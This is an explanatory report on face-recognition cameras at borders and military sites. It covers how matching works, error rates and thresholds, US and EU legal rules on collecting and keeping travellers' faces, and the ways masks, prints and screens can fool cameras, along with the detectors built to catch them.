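# Security requirements for face-recognition cameras at borders and military sites

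## How does a face-recognition camera work, and what has to be protected?

Face recognition is the automated comparison of face images to judge whether they show the same person. Border agencies use it to check travellers against their passport photographs, armed forces use it to control who enters a base, and police forces use it to look for wanted people in crowds. The camera is one part of a system that also includes a program for turning faces into numbers, a store of faces to compare against, a setting for how alike two faces must be to count as a match, and usually a network connecting them. The system makes mistakes even when nobody attacks it, and an attacker can find something to steal, fake or switch off in every part of it.

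### One face, from camera to record

*Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025) describes step by step what happens to the picture of a passenger flying to the United States. Under this rule, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) may photograph all foreigners who enter or leave the country.

Before the traveler arrives, the airline sends U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) a list of passengers. CBP gathers the photographs it already holds of those passengers from passports, visas, immigration applications and earlier inspections. Its matching service, the Traveler Verification Service, computes a template, a list of numbers used to compare faces, from each photograph. The templates for the flight go into a private cloud and form a gallery, the set of stored faces that a search runs against.

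At the inspection booth, a camera takes the traveler's picture, and software checks whether the frame contains a face and whether the image is good enough to use. Singal reports in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (2026) that tests by the US standards institute NIST, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the UN refugee agency found that poor quality scores do not always predict matching failures. A system that rejects every low-scoring picture will therefore reject some that the matching program could have matched correctly.

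The system then sends the picture over an encrypted connection to the cloud, where a service computes a template from it and compares that template with those in the gallery. Each comparison gives a similarity score. If a score is above a set threshold, the system declares a match and retrieves the traveler's record, and she goes on to an officer, who decides whether to admit her. If no score is above the threshold, staff take her fingerprints or examine her passport by hand. The system logs the crossing and stores the new photograph, or deletes it within 12 hours if she is a US citizen.

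According to CBP, some cameras on the network belong to airports, carriers, another federal agency or a foreign commercial partner. CBP also says that for arrivals by air, face recognition has replaced the passport scan as the way to retrieve a traveller's file. A wrong match could therefore show the officer somebody else's file.

### Verification and identification

Verification (1:1) compares a live face with a photograph of one claimed person, such as the one in a passport. Identification (1:N) searches for a live face among many stored faces. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) describes its flight check as verifying identity because the aim is to confirm that the traveller is one of the people it expects. But the check still works by searching a gallery of stored faces, and every face in the gallery adds a chance of a wrong match.

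Pedestrians at a land border have no passenger list, so CBP compares the live picture 1:1 with the traveller's document when it can. It may also build a local gallery of people who often cross at that post. The privacy group EPIC, which opposes the programme, counted 163 land crossings with face recognition for pedestrians by October 2024.

Searches also come in two kinds, which NIST (2021) distinguished by threshold in its tests of identification software. With the threshold at zero, the program always returns its nearest candidates, and a human examiner sorts through them, as in a criminal investigation. With a threshold above zero, the program returns only candidates whose scores are high enough. Border gates and live cameras need the second kind, since nobody could review a list of candidates for every passer-by.

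### Where the cameras stand

A passport e-gate is the clearest example of verification. The traveller places the passport on a reader, which reads the photograph stored on the chip, and a camera in the gate photographs the traveller's face. The gate opens if the two images are similar enough. One officer often supervises several gates and can give little attention to each face.

CBP's cloud service also checks travellers on departure, using a camera at the boarding gate that may belong to the airline. CBP officers are usually not at the gate. Some airlines accept a successful match in place of a boarding pass. When a traveller fails to match, the service alerts an enforcement team through a mobile device.

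In a military vehicle lane the driver stays in the car, so the camera must work through window glass and despite glare, darkness and awkward angles. The gallery holds people with permission to enter, and a guard takes over when the comparison fails. Armed forces write their own requirements for these lanes. At civilian borders, CBP is running technical demonstrations to find out whether gallery matching is also feasible for travellers in private vehicles.

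A door reader in a guarded building serves a small, known group of staff. It may compare a face with the holder's badge (1:1) or search a few hundred enrolled people. Some readers store the face templates in the wall unit, where a thief with simple tools can reach them.

Handheld scanners let a soldier or border officer photograph someone in the field. The scanner either sends the picture to a distant server or searches a copy of the gallery stored on the device. A stored copy lets the scanner work without a signal, but losing the scanner may then expose the gallery.

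A watchlist camera in a public place compares the faces it films with a gallery of people an authority wants to find. People do not stop or pose for it, and most of those it films have no connection with the list.

### What the threshold decides

Any face-recognition system has two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

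Suppose a tester runs twenty comparisons on a scale from 0 to 100. In ten of them both pictures show the same person, and the scores are 91, 88, 86, 83, 80, 77, 74, 69, 62 and 55. In the other ten the pictures show different people, and the scores are 71, 64, 58, 49, 44, 40, 35, 31, 22 and 15. Three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
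| 50 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 65 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 75 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Real programs separate the two groups far better than this, but some overlap remains, so no threshold removes both errors at once. A better program shrinks the overlap. Changing the threshold only lets the operator reduce one error by accepting more of the other.

The choice depends on the setting. At an e-gate, a false match lets an impostor through, while a false non-match sends an honest traveller to a desk. At a watchlist camera, a false match gets an innocent person stopped, while a false non-match lets a wanted person walk past. An impostor at an e-gate has to look like one particular person, but someone avoiding a watchlist only has to avoid matching anyone on it, and lowering their head may be enough.

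Searching also raises the chance of error, because each face in the gallery is another opportunity for a false match. With a false match rate of FMR and a gallery of N faces, the chance that a person who is not in the gallery will match somebody in it is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or about FMR × N when that product is small. At a false match rate of one in a million, a gallery of 300 people from one flight gives a false alert in about 0.03% of searches, a gallery of 10,000 in about 1%, and a gallery of a million in about 63%. This is a large part of why CBP builds a small gallery for each flight.

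The simple formula assumes that all faces are equally easy to confuse. NIST (2022) instead groups people by age, sex and country of birth and uses a separate false match rate for each pair of groups. A traveller's total risk of a false match then depends on how many people from each group are in the gallery, so two galleries of equal size can carry different risks for the same traveller. NIST also notes that false matches increase with gallery size as predicted in some search programs but not in others, so an operator has to measure the rate on the actual system.

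### Forty false alerts for nine true ones

Suppose 40,000 people pass a watchlist camera in a day and 10 of them are on the list. The system detects 90% of the listed people, which gives 9 true alerts and one miss. It also raises a false alert for 0.1% of the other 39,990, which is about 40 people. The operators receive about 49 alerts, and fewer than one in five is correct.

False alerts outnumber true ones because listed people are rare. An error rate of one in a thousand is small for any individual, but thousands of people pass the camera for each one who is on the list. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but also causes the system to miss more listed people. If a stricter setting cut the false alerts to 4 and detection to 70%, the operators would get 7 true alerts and miss 3 people. False alerts also increase with the length of the list. At a false match rate of one in a million,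 a list of 1,000 faces produces a false alert rate of 0.1%, so doubling the list to 2,000 would produce about 80 false alerts from the same crowd. An alert therefore justifies a second look by an officer but is a poor reason to detain someone.

### How accurate the systems are

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face-recognition software. It split its former Face Recognition Vendor Test in two, and the part covering identity is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, or FRTE (NIST, *Face Technology Evaluations*). The FRTE has separate 1:1 and 1:N tracks. Since October 2026, newcomers have had to reach a minimum 1:1 accuracy before NIST will test their 1:N programs (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

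The gaps between the leading programs narrowed in the August results, with vendors competing on scale and on matching faces in profile (Singal, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, 2026). A month later, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose to the top ranks of the 1:N tests (Singal, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, 2026). Rankings depend on the test, so a vendor's claim to be "number one at NIST" means little unless the vendor names the test and the threshold. Despite the general improvement, differences between demographic groups persisted in the September 1:1 results (Singal, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, 2026).

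CBP cites a match rate above 98% for its own system, based on internal analysis and NIST's report on demographic effects. The NIST report covered nearly 200 algorithms, so one percentage cannot describe them all. It dates from December 2019, so it is also a poor guide to the software of 2026.

A report published on 17 January 2025 by DHS, CBP's parent department, provides more direct evidence. DHS had identified 14 uses of face recognition and face capture and reported on eight, including air entry, air exit, pedestrian entry by land and airport identity checks, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition*. The systems in full operation worked more than 99% of the time on average. DHS also tested the identity check at airport security, a 1:1 comparison with the traveller's document, on more than 1,600 volunteers. The check took 23 seconds on average,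 according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says*, and the lowest matching rate for any group was 98%, among volunteers who identified as Black.

The CBP systems showed similar gaps. MeriTalk reports matching rates of 98% for people with darker skin and over 99% for people with lighter skin. At the touchless portals for pre-approved travellers, the rate was 97% for people aged 18 to 30 and over 99% for other ages, so the younger travellers failed to match about three times as often. Biometric Update's *DHS releases 'comprehensive' report on use of face biometric systems* quotes DHS as saying that it designed this round of tests to detect differences of 5 percentage points or more. DHS declined to say whether smaller differences were real.

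In a prototype for pre-screened air passengers, the worst result came from the quality check, in which software confirms that a picture contains a face before any matching. The check worked 88% to 97% of the time, and its success varied with skin tone, race, gender and age. Matching succeeded in over 99% of cases. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport checkpoints, added a manual capture step that takes 2 to 3 seconds.

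These percentages mostly measure convenience, because they record how often the system recognised cooperative people who presented their own faces. A system could score 99% on that test and still accept a good mask, and a low match threshold would even improve the score. The 1% it fails to recognise also matters for security. Among 40,000 travellers, 400 would be sent to the fallback check, so that check needs to be sound.

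### What has to be protected

Security engineers group the requirements under four properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see the images, templates and logs. Integrity means nobody can alter them, or the software, without permission. Authenticity means the picture shows a real person in front of this camera, and the stored face belongs to the name beside it. Availability means the system works when the guards need it. Each property can fail at several points in the system.

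| Point in the chain | What can go wrong | Property lost |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | An applicant obtains a passport with a morph, a face image blended from two people so that it matches both | Authenticity |
| Capture | Someone shows the camera a mask, a print or a screen (a presentation attack) | Authenticity |
| Link from camera to program | Someone replaces the camera's signal with false images (an injection attack) | Authenticity, integrity |
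| The camera as a device on a network | An outsider watches the pictures or turns the camera off | Confidentiality, availability |
| Comparison and threshold | An intruder or insider changes the software or lowers the threshold | Integrity |
| Stored photographs and templates | A thief copies them, or an intruder adds or removes a face | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Decision and log | Travel records leak, or someone edits them | Confidentiality, integrity |
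| Network and cloud service | An outage stops all matching | Availability |

Protecting one part of the system rarely protects the next. Encrypting the link from the camera keeps outsiders from reading or changing the picture in transit, but it doesn't stop someone from wearing a mask to fool the camera. Storing templates instead of photographs helps less than it seems to, because template inversion can reconstruct a recognisable face from a stolen template. The person affected cannot replace their face as they could a stolen password.

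The camera's availability has to be protected because an outage can weaken security as well as cause delays. When matching stops, the site falls back on a guard comparing faces with documents, perhaps while a queue builds up. An impostor who would fail the automatic comparison may have a better chance of getting past the guard, which gives some attackers a reason to break the camera.

The data can also be misused when every part of the chain works correctly. An agency that holds a gallery, a log of crossings and a network of cameras can use them for purposes beyond the one that justified them, which is known as function creep. Encryption does not prevent this, because the agency holds the keys. The restraints are legal limits on what the agency may collect and a retention period, after which it must delete a record.

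## What does the law demand of border cameras, and whom does it exempt?

US and EU laws on border cameras set out in detail who must be photographed and how long an authority may keep the picture, but they contain much less about how well the equipment must resist a mask or a false signal. They also allow large exemptions. US citizens can decline the photograph, European passport gates may be exempt from the strictest duties on artificial intelligence, and the EU's AI law does not cover cameras with a purely military use.

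### Whom the United States photographs

The US rule on biometric entry and exit took effect on 26 December 2025. It lets DHS photograph any alien entering or leaving the country. An alien is anyone who is not a US citizen or national, so permanent residents are included. The rule allows the photographs "to determine the alien's identity or for other lawful purposes", and "other lawful purposes" leaves room for uses unrelated to checking a passport.

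The earlier regulations allowed exit checks only as pilot programmes, at no more than 15 air and sea ports. The new regulations drop that cap and also cover departures from places that are not official ports of entry, such as a dock for pleasure boats. CBP expects to have the system running for both entry and exit at all commercial airports and seaports within three to five years. It has not yet chosen a method for private vehicles, private aircraft and people who leave on foot or by sea.

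If a foreign traveller refuses the photograph on arrival, an officer may find them inadmissible. Refusing on departure may count as a breach of the terms of their stay. Travellers are not penalised if the camera is broken. Staff check their documents by hand, and the travel record lacks a biometric confirmation.

### Children, diplomats and Canadians

The rule removes the exemptions for diplomats and most Canadian travellers only for photographs, according to its text in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Identity Week's *DHS issues final rule to expand biometric entry/exit* can mislead when it reports that the exemptions would go.

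The amended regulations cover photographs in one paragraph, which has no exemptions, and "other biometrics", chiefly fingerprints, in another, which keeps the old exemptions. These cover people under 14 or over 79, holders of most diplomatic, international-organisation and NATO visas, certain Taiwanese officials, and Canadian visitors who need no visa. An officer at the border may therefore photograph a six-year-old or an ambassador but may not ordinarily demand their fingerprints. DHS can still take any biometrics for law enforcement, or from people who try to cross between official ports.

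According to CBP, the previous age limits arose because fingerprints are hard to collect from children and elderly people, and because police traditionally did not run criminal checks on children. CBP argues that neither reason applies to photographs used to confirm identity. It also wants to link children's immigration records to their adult records, which it expects to help combat trafficking. It adds that internal studies of matching accuracy no longer support exempting these age groups.

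### How a citizen declines

A US citizen who does not want to be photographed can tell the gate agent or officer, who then checks the passport by hand. US nationals who are not citizens, mostly people born in American Samoa, can also opt out, but dual nationals who present a foreign passport cannot. CBP processes them as foreigners and keeps the picture unless they can produce evidence of US citizenship.

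Declining a face scan is harder in practice than the rule suggests. CBP acknowledges complaints from citizens who say that, after they declined, staff sent them for further inspection or told them they could not board. It also concedes that some sites may have lacked adequate signs. Travellers who have not seen a notice are unlikely to know that they can ask to opt out.

### Twelve hours or 75 years

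The sharpest difference between citizens and everyone else comes after the match, when the system decides what to keep.

| Record | How long the authorities keep it |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a US citizen | Up to 12 hours after CBP confirms identity and citizenship |
| Photograph of anyone else, in the matching cloud | A number of hours, depending on the mode of travel |
| The same photograph, in CBP's passenger-screening system | Up to 14 days |
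| The same photograph, in the DHS biometric database | Up to 75 years |
| Biographic record of a crossing by a citizen or permanent resident | 15 years |
| Biographic record of a crossing by a temporary visitor | 75 years |

The 14-day limit applies only to the system CBP uses to confirm identities and audit the matching software. A visitor's photograph also goes to IDENT, the department's main biometric database, where it can stay for 75 years. A citizen's photograph is deleted quickly, but the record of her border crossing is kept for 15 years.

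During the public consultation, DHS was asked whether CBP could delete the biometrics and keep only the record of entry or exit. DHS replied that it could not, because several statutes require it to compare biometrics on arrival and departure. That explains why it must keep an arrival photograph until the traveller leaves, but not why it keeps the photograph for decades afterwards. DHS gives a separate reason for the 75-year retention period, which is the need to hold biometrics of "subjects of interest" in immigration, border and police work. Most visitors will never be subjects of interest, but the 75-year period covers them too.

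### Security rules outside the regulation

The new paragraphs of the American regulations cover who must give biometrics and what may happen to those who refuse. They do not set retention periods or security standards, which appear instead in record schedules, privacy assessments and CBP's agreements with its partners. An agency can change a privacy assessment more easily than a regulation, so the limits that matter most to a traveller have a weaker legal basis than the duty to be photographed.

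Under its agreement with CBP, an airline or airport that uses the agency's matching service must send pictures over an encrypted connection from cameras that meet CBP's specifications. It may not keep the pictures for its own business, must delete them as soon as it has sent them, and must let CBP audit the deletion. CBP's performance standard for air exit requires the system to correctly accept at least 97% of the travellers it covers and to keep its false acceptance rate at or below 0.1%.

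On a flight with 300 such passengers, the first figure allows nine failed matches. Commenters on the rule had asked for a minimum accuracy across demographic groups. The published figure is an average over all travellers, so the system could meet it even if it were much less accurate for one group.

One commenter also asked what protection people would have if their data leaked. DHS pointed to its procedures for reporting and investigating privacy incidents, which let a response team decide on remedies and don't guarantee any particular one.

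### What Europe records

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps with a central database of non-EU nationals who visit for up to 90 days in any 180-day period. According to the European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026), it has operated at all the EU's external border crossing points, except those of Cyprus and Ireland, since 10 April 2026. EU citizens are exempt, as US citizens largely are from the American system.

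According to *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* (Wahl, 2026), the database holds a facial image, fingerprints and the personal data in the travel document. It also holds the time and place of each entry and exit, and any refusal of entry. Visitors who need no visa give four fingerprints. Those with a visa have usually given theirs already, and these are stored in a separate visa database. Children under 12 are photographed but give no fingerprints. eu-LISA (2026), the EU agency that runs the system, reports that border posts recorded 978,940 fingerprint exemptions in the first quarter of 2026, mainly for young children and people who physically could not give prints.

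Regulation (EU) 2017/2226, the law that created the EES, sets the retention periods. The system keeps each crossing record for three years after the exit. It keeps the traveller's file, including the facial image, for three years and a day after the last exit if the person has not come back. Each new trip restarts this period, so the system may never delete the facial image of someone who visits every summer. If the system has no exit on record, it keeps the data for five years after the permitted stay expired. It normally keeps the data of EU citizens' family members for one year after exit.

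Even the five-year period is a fifteenth of the American maximum of 75 years, although the core task of both systems is to match arrivals with departures.

### Who may search the European records

Border guards at the crossing point verify a known traveller's live face or fingerprints against that person's file in the database (1:1). If they find no file, or the verification fails, they can search the database with the biometrics (1:N), which may reveal that the traveller registered earlier under another name. Visa and immigration authorities can also consult the database for their own tasks.

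Police access has more conditions. The case must concern terrorism or another serious crime, which for most purposes means an offence on an EU list with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The search must be necessary and proportionate in a specific case, and the police need reasonable grounds to think it will help. A separate central access point checks these conditions before it runs the search, though in an emergency it can check them afterwards. Europol, the EU's police agency, has access under similar conditions.

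These conditions limit function creep but do not rule it out. The EU planned from the start to let police use a border database, and a later law could add further uses without any change to the cameras.

### Security duties on eu-LISA and the member states

The regulation makes eu-LISA responsible for the central system, the interfaces that connect each country to it, and the communication network. Each member state is responsible for its own equipment and staff, and for the data before and during transmission to the national interface.

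Both sides must have a security plan that covers business continuity and disaster recovery. They must keep unauthorised people away from the equipment, stop anyone reading, copying, changing or deleting data without permission, and encrypt data in transit. Each user must have an individual identity and may see only the data their job requires. The system logs who looked at what, when and why, so that supervisors can trace misuse. Member states must report security incidents, and data-protection authorities must audit the processing at least every three years. An audit of the Schengen Information System, an older database that eu-LISA also manages, is a better guide than the legal text to how well such duties are met in practice.

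This list suits a database better than a camera, because none of these measures would stop someone wearing a good mask. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's general law on border checks, covers part of that gap by requiring a border guard to supervise self-service machines and watch for fraudulent or abnormal use. But one officer may be watching several gates at once, as described in the previous section.

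Technical specifications can add detail where the laws are general. CEN/TS 18139:2025, from the European standards body CEN, covers the capture of the face image but not other IT security. Such a specification binds an operator only if a law or contract requires it. A border authority that bought cameras to this specification would still have to write its own requirements for the network, the database and staff accounts.

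### Crossings and refusals

The Commission has published running totals since the EES began operating in October 2025. The April figures below come from Agence Europe's *‘Entry/Exit system’ becomes fully operational in Schengen area* (2026), and the August figures from The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026). The latest come from a press conference by Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for migration, which the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje covered in *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026).

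| Date (2026) | Crossings recorded | People refused entry | Of these, security threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | 45 million | 24,000 | 600 |
| 21 August | Over 160 million | Over 50,000 | Over 1,500 |
| 29 September | 210 million | 70,000 | About 2,000 |

The September total of 210 million probably counts entries and exits together, as the August total did, although Oslobođenje describes it as people who entered. If it counts both, border guards refused roughly one arrival in 1,500.

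Brunner attributed the 70,000 refusals to incorrect and false documents, but eu-LISA's official breakdown for the first quarter shows that two other grounds accounted for 58% of the 19,985 refusals in that period. Travellers had not sufficiently justified the purpose and conditions of their stay in 7,202 cases, and had already used up their permitted days in 4,353. A guard can question someone about the purpose of a trip without a camera, and detecting overstays depends more on reliable entry and exit dates than on face recognition.

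The totals therefore show how many people the guards turned away while the system was running, but not how many of them face recognition caught. The published breakdown does not include the number of travellers whose face or fingerprints matched a file under another name, which would be a more useful figure. eu-LISA's *EES Quarterly Report Q1 2026* (2026) also covers only the border posts where the system was already working and gives no figures on overstayers.

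### When the record is wrong

Even after the EES became fully operational in April, not every crossing was recorded. The rules still allowed border posts some flexibility until September, Agence Europe reported. In August, authorities had to switch the system off when too many travellers arrived at once, and collected no biometrics while it was off, according to Macdonald (2026) in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*.

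Such a gap can harm a traveller later. If the database records her entry but not her exit, she appears to have overstayed, even if she left on time. Pasola reported in *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban* (November 2026) that growing numbers of British passport holders had told the consumer group Which? that authorities had wrongly accused them of overstaying. The next day, Euronews warned in *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe?* (2026) that errors could cause thousands of travellers to be wrongly flagged.

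If the system misses a traveller's exit, it keeps their record for five years instead of three unless somebody corrects the mistake. Travellers have a legal right to correction, and they can rebut the presumption of overstaying with other evidence, such as a boarding pass, but they must find that evidence themselves.

### Which border cameras the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs the matching software whichever database it uses, whereas the EES regulation governs only one database. The Act puts its heaviest ordinary duties on systems with uses it lists as high-risk, and border cameras can fall under two entries in that list.

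The first entry covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The second entry covers software that authorities use in migration, asylum or border control to detect, recognise or identify people, but excludes "the verification of travel documents".

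A program that only checks whether a passport is genuine clearly falls under that last exclusion. It is less clear whether a gate that compares a live face with the passport photograph does too. The first entry excludes 1:1 verification, which suggests that lawmakers saw such comparisons as lower risk, and manufacturers have an obvious interest in reading the second entry the same way.

| Camera | Position under the AI Act |
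|---|---|
| Passport gate comparing a face with the document (1:1) | Probably outside the high-risk list, though the wording leaves room for dispute |
| Border post searching a database for a traveller's face (1:N) | High-risk |
| Police camera searching for wanted people live in a public place | Banned, apart from narrow exceptions that need prior authorisation |
| Camera used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes | Outside the Act |

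The ban in the third row does not apply at border checkpoints. It covers publicly accessible spaces, which exclude border control areas according to the Act's introductory recitals. An airport contains both kinds of space, so the same watchlist camera could be almost entirely banned in the check-in hall but subject only to the high-risk duties at passport control. Britain is not bound by the Act, and its police use live face recognition under separate national rules.

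The exclusion for military and national-security use depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. It ends if anyone uses the system for another purpose. For example, a camera at a barracks gate comes within the Act if the local police start using it to look for suspects. Armed forces set their own requirements for excluded systems.

### What high-risk status requires

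Article 15 of the Act, its main security provision, requires developers to give high-risk systems an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must also make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance. The article lists attacks to guard against where relevant, including tampering with training data or ready-made components, inputs crafted to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality.

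A mask or a doctored image fits the description of a crafted input reasonably well. But if a 1:1 passport gate is not high-risk, Article 15 does not apply to it, even though that is where an impostor has most to gain from a mask.

The article sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum rate at which a camera may accept masks, and leaves such details to technical standards. For the border entry in the list, developers also assess their own compliance, without an outside body. The strength of the duty will depend a good deal on the standards they choose to test against.

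The Act normally requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote identification match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. The requirement also applies only to remote identification, so it probably does not cover a traveller who stops and looks into a camera. A match at the booth may then rest on one officer's judgement, although many alerts can be false when a camera searches for faces that rarely appear, as the previous section showed.

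The second difference is public access. Developers and public authorities must register most high-risk systems in a public database, but systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker, but it also prevents journalists and travellers from looking up which matching system a border post uses.

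### When the duties start

The ban on live identification by police has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Whether Article 15 already binds a new border system depends on the final form of that amendment, so a buyer should check the current version of Article 113, which sets the dates.

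Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases, including the EES, need not comply until 31 December 2030 if they enter service before 2 August 2027. The EES, Europe's largest collection of travellers' faces, would therefore be among the last border systems to come under the Act.

### Who holds the key

The AI Act does not specify where operators should store face data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed that question for airports in a May 2024 opinion. The French regulator had asked whether airports and airlines could use face recognition to speed passengers through security, bag drop, boarding and lounges. The opinion covers only passengers who agree to take part and does not apply to border control.

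The Board considered that storing the template on the passenger's own phone could comply with the EU's general data protection law, given sufficient safeguards. It took the same view of central storage by the airport if the template is encrypted and only the passenger has the key. It rejected arrangements in which the airport, or an airline with its cloud provider, stores the templates centrally and controls them itself.

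The reasoning depends on how much a single break-in would expose. If each passenger holds their own key, a thief who copies the airport's encrypted store can read a passenger's data only with that passenger's key. If the operator holds the keys, an intruder with the operator's access can read everything, and so can the operator's staff.

By that test, both the American gallery and the EES are the kind of system the Board rejected, because the authorities control the data and the means to read them. This does not make either unlawful, since the American system is outside EU law and the EES has its own regulation. But central storage carries the same technical risk at a border as at a boarding gate, so border authorities need a reason for it that airports lack.

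### Is central storage necessary?

CBP wants face-recognition cameras to catch people who travel on somebody else's papers, since a check of names and passport numbers cannot establish that the person holding a document is its owner. CBP also wants to confirm that visitors leave. DHS estimates that about 854,000 people who had arrived by air or sea overstayed in the 2022 financial year, 3.67% of those expected to depart. Brunner makes a similar case for Europe, saying the authorities there now know exactly who enters, when and where, and who has to leave.

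The first aim does not need a central database. CBP describes the photograph in an electronic passport as the best tool against passport fraud, and it compares pedestrians 1:1 with their documents when it can. That comparison needs only the traveller, the passport and a camera. It fails when the passport is the problem, for example when one person holds two genuine passports in different names. Finding that person requires searching stored faces, which is the strongest argument for central storage.

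The second aim, matching arrivals with departures, requires keeping the arrival record until the traveller leaves and for a limited time afterwards, in case of a dispute or later visit. Europe allows three years for this, or five if no exit is recorded. DHS has not explained why matching should take 75 years, and its argument that the data may help future investigations would justify keeping anybody's data indefinitely.

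The evidence of benefit is also thin. CBP reports that its exit pilots documented "hundreds" of people who had entered the country without permission, a small number compared with the overstay estimate. It estimates the programme's net cost at about $70 million a year but could not quantify the security gain or the loss of privacy. DHS adopted the proposal without substantive changes, although most of the 320 public comments opposed it on grounds including privacy, immigration policy and cost.

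## Can a mask, a photograph or a screen fool the camera?

A mask, a photograph or a screen can fool a camera that feeds only a matching program. The program does not check whether the face belongs to a living person, so a good photograph of the right person can score about as well as the person. Operators therefore add presentation attack detection, a second program or sensor that checks only whether the face is real. These detectors catch familiar attacks well but unfamiliar ones much less reliably.

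### Impersonation and evasion

Under the international standard ISO/IEC 30107, a presentation attack is anything a person shows a biometric sensor to interfere with the system. It can be an object, such as a mask, or the attacker's own body. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) distinguish two aims in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, NIST's test of software that detects these attacks. An impersonator wants the system to accept them as a particular person, while an evader wants it not to recognise them.

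Impersonation is the main worry at a passport gate or a barracks door, while evasion is the main worry at a watchlist camera. The two can overlap, since a wanted person who passes as somebody else has also avoided recognition.

Evasion is harder to police because innocent people also cover their faces. NIST counted ordinary surgical and fabric face masks among its evasion attacks. A detector can flag a covered face, but the operator still needs a rule for what the guard does next.

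### Why a plain matcher accepts a picture

Developers train matchers to ignore differences in lighting, camera, age and expression, because these vary between genuine pictures of the same person. A printed photograph differs from the live face in much the same ways, so the matcher tends to ignore those differences too. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which, with few exceptions, matchers accepted prints and screens more than 90% of the time. In those experiments, matchers that were more accurate on genuine faces appeared easier to fool.

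Masks fool face-recognition systems less consistently than printed photographs do. In older experiments, most matchers accepted rigid 3D masks more than 78% of the time. A later test tried custom silicone masks of eight people on two commercial systems. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the highest acceptance rate was 28.2%, and at 0.01% the systems rejected the masks. A print copies a photograph of the target, but a mask-maker has to reproduce the face in another material, and small errors lower the match score.

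Skilled make-up can also fool the camera by altering the shading and contours that a matcher measures. Patterned glasses have a design that exploits the matching program, pushing its score towards another identity. In one small experiment, the matcher identified wearers as the person they were imitating in an average of about 68% of video frames.

A face printed on clothing works like a paper print if the system picks out that face instead of the wearer's. Ibsen and colleagues note that border authorities have identified printed shirts as a possible means of attack.

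### What each defence looks for

| Defence | Physical cue | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Texture analysis | Ink dots, paper grain, the pixel pattern of a screen | Good masks, make-up, compressed pictures |
| Depth sensing | A print or screen is flat and a face is not | Masks, and cloth that takes on a shape |
| Near-infrared camera | Skin, ink and screens reflect or emit infrared differently | Materials that resemble skin in infrared |
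| Blood-flow measurement | Skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat | Movement, changing light, short captures |
| Challenge and response | A live person can blink or turn their head on request | A mask-wearer can do so too, and the queue slows |
| A guard watching the lane | Hands, devices, odd clothing, behaviour outside the frame | One officer may be watching several gates |

Texture analysis needs only the picture, so an operator can add it to an existing camera or run it on a remote server. Depth and infrared checks need extra hardware at the camera. NIST notes that cameras at some countries' border posts lack this hardware and depend on software that examines the picture after it arrives.

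A second check helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. For example, a flat screen showing a very sharp image may pass a texture check but fail a depth check. Adding a second texture check may help less, because both can miss the same mask.

### An attended gate and an unattended door

An attacker impersonating someone at a passport e-gate needs that person's passport as well as a likeness of their face. An officer is present, the lane usually admits one person at a time, and a failed attempt sends the attacker to a desk. An unattended door has none of these obstacles. If its camera searches a gallery of staff and the door doesn't require a badge, a photograph of any employee might be enough, and the attacker can come back at night and try again.

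Borders and military sites should also set their detectors differently. NIST gives e-gates as an example of a place that normally limits false alarms, because nearly all travellers are genuine and each alarm takes up staff time. If a strict detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine people, it would send 500 of a gate's 10,000 daily travellers to the desk, while at a military door used by 200 staff, ten people would have to try again or call a guard.

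An unattended door can use a much stricter detector setting than an e-gate, and it needs one. It should also require a badge or code, lock after a few failed attempts, and alert someone when the detector flags a possible fake. An e-gate set for convenience relies on its officer to catch fakes that the software misses.

### How ISO/IEC 30107-3 counts errors

Part 3 of the standard sets out how to test detectors and report the results. It uses two main error rates:

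- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector wrongly takes for genuine faces.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine faces that it wrongly takes for attacks.

As with a matcher, moving the detector's threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. A claim of "99% detection" therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how many genuine people the detector refused at the same setting.

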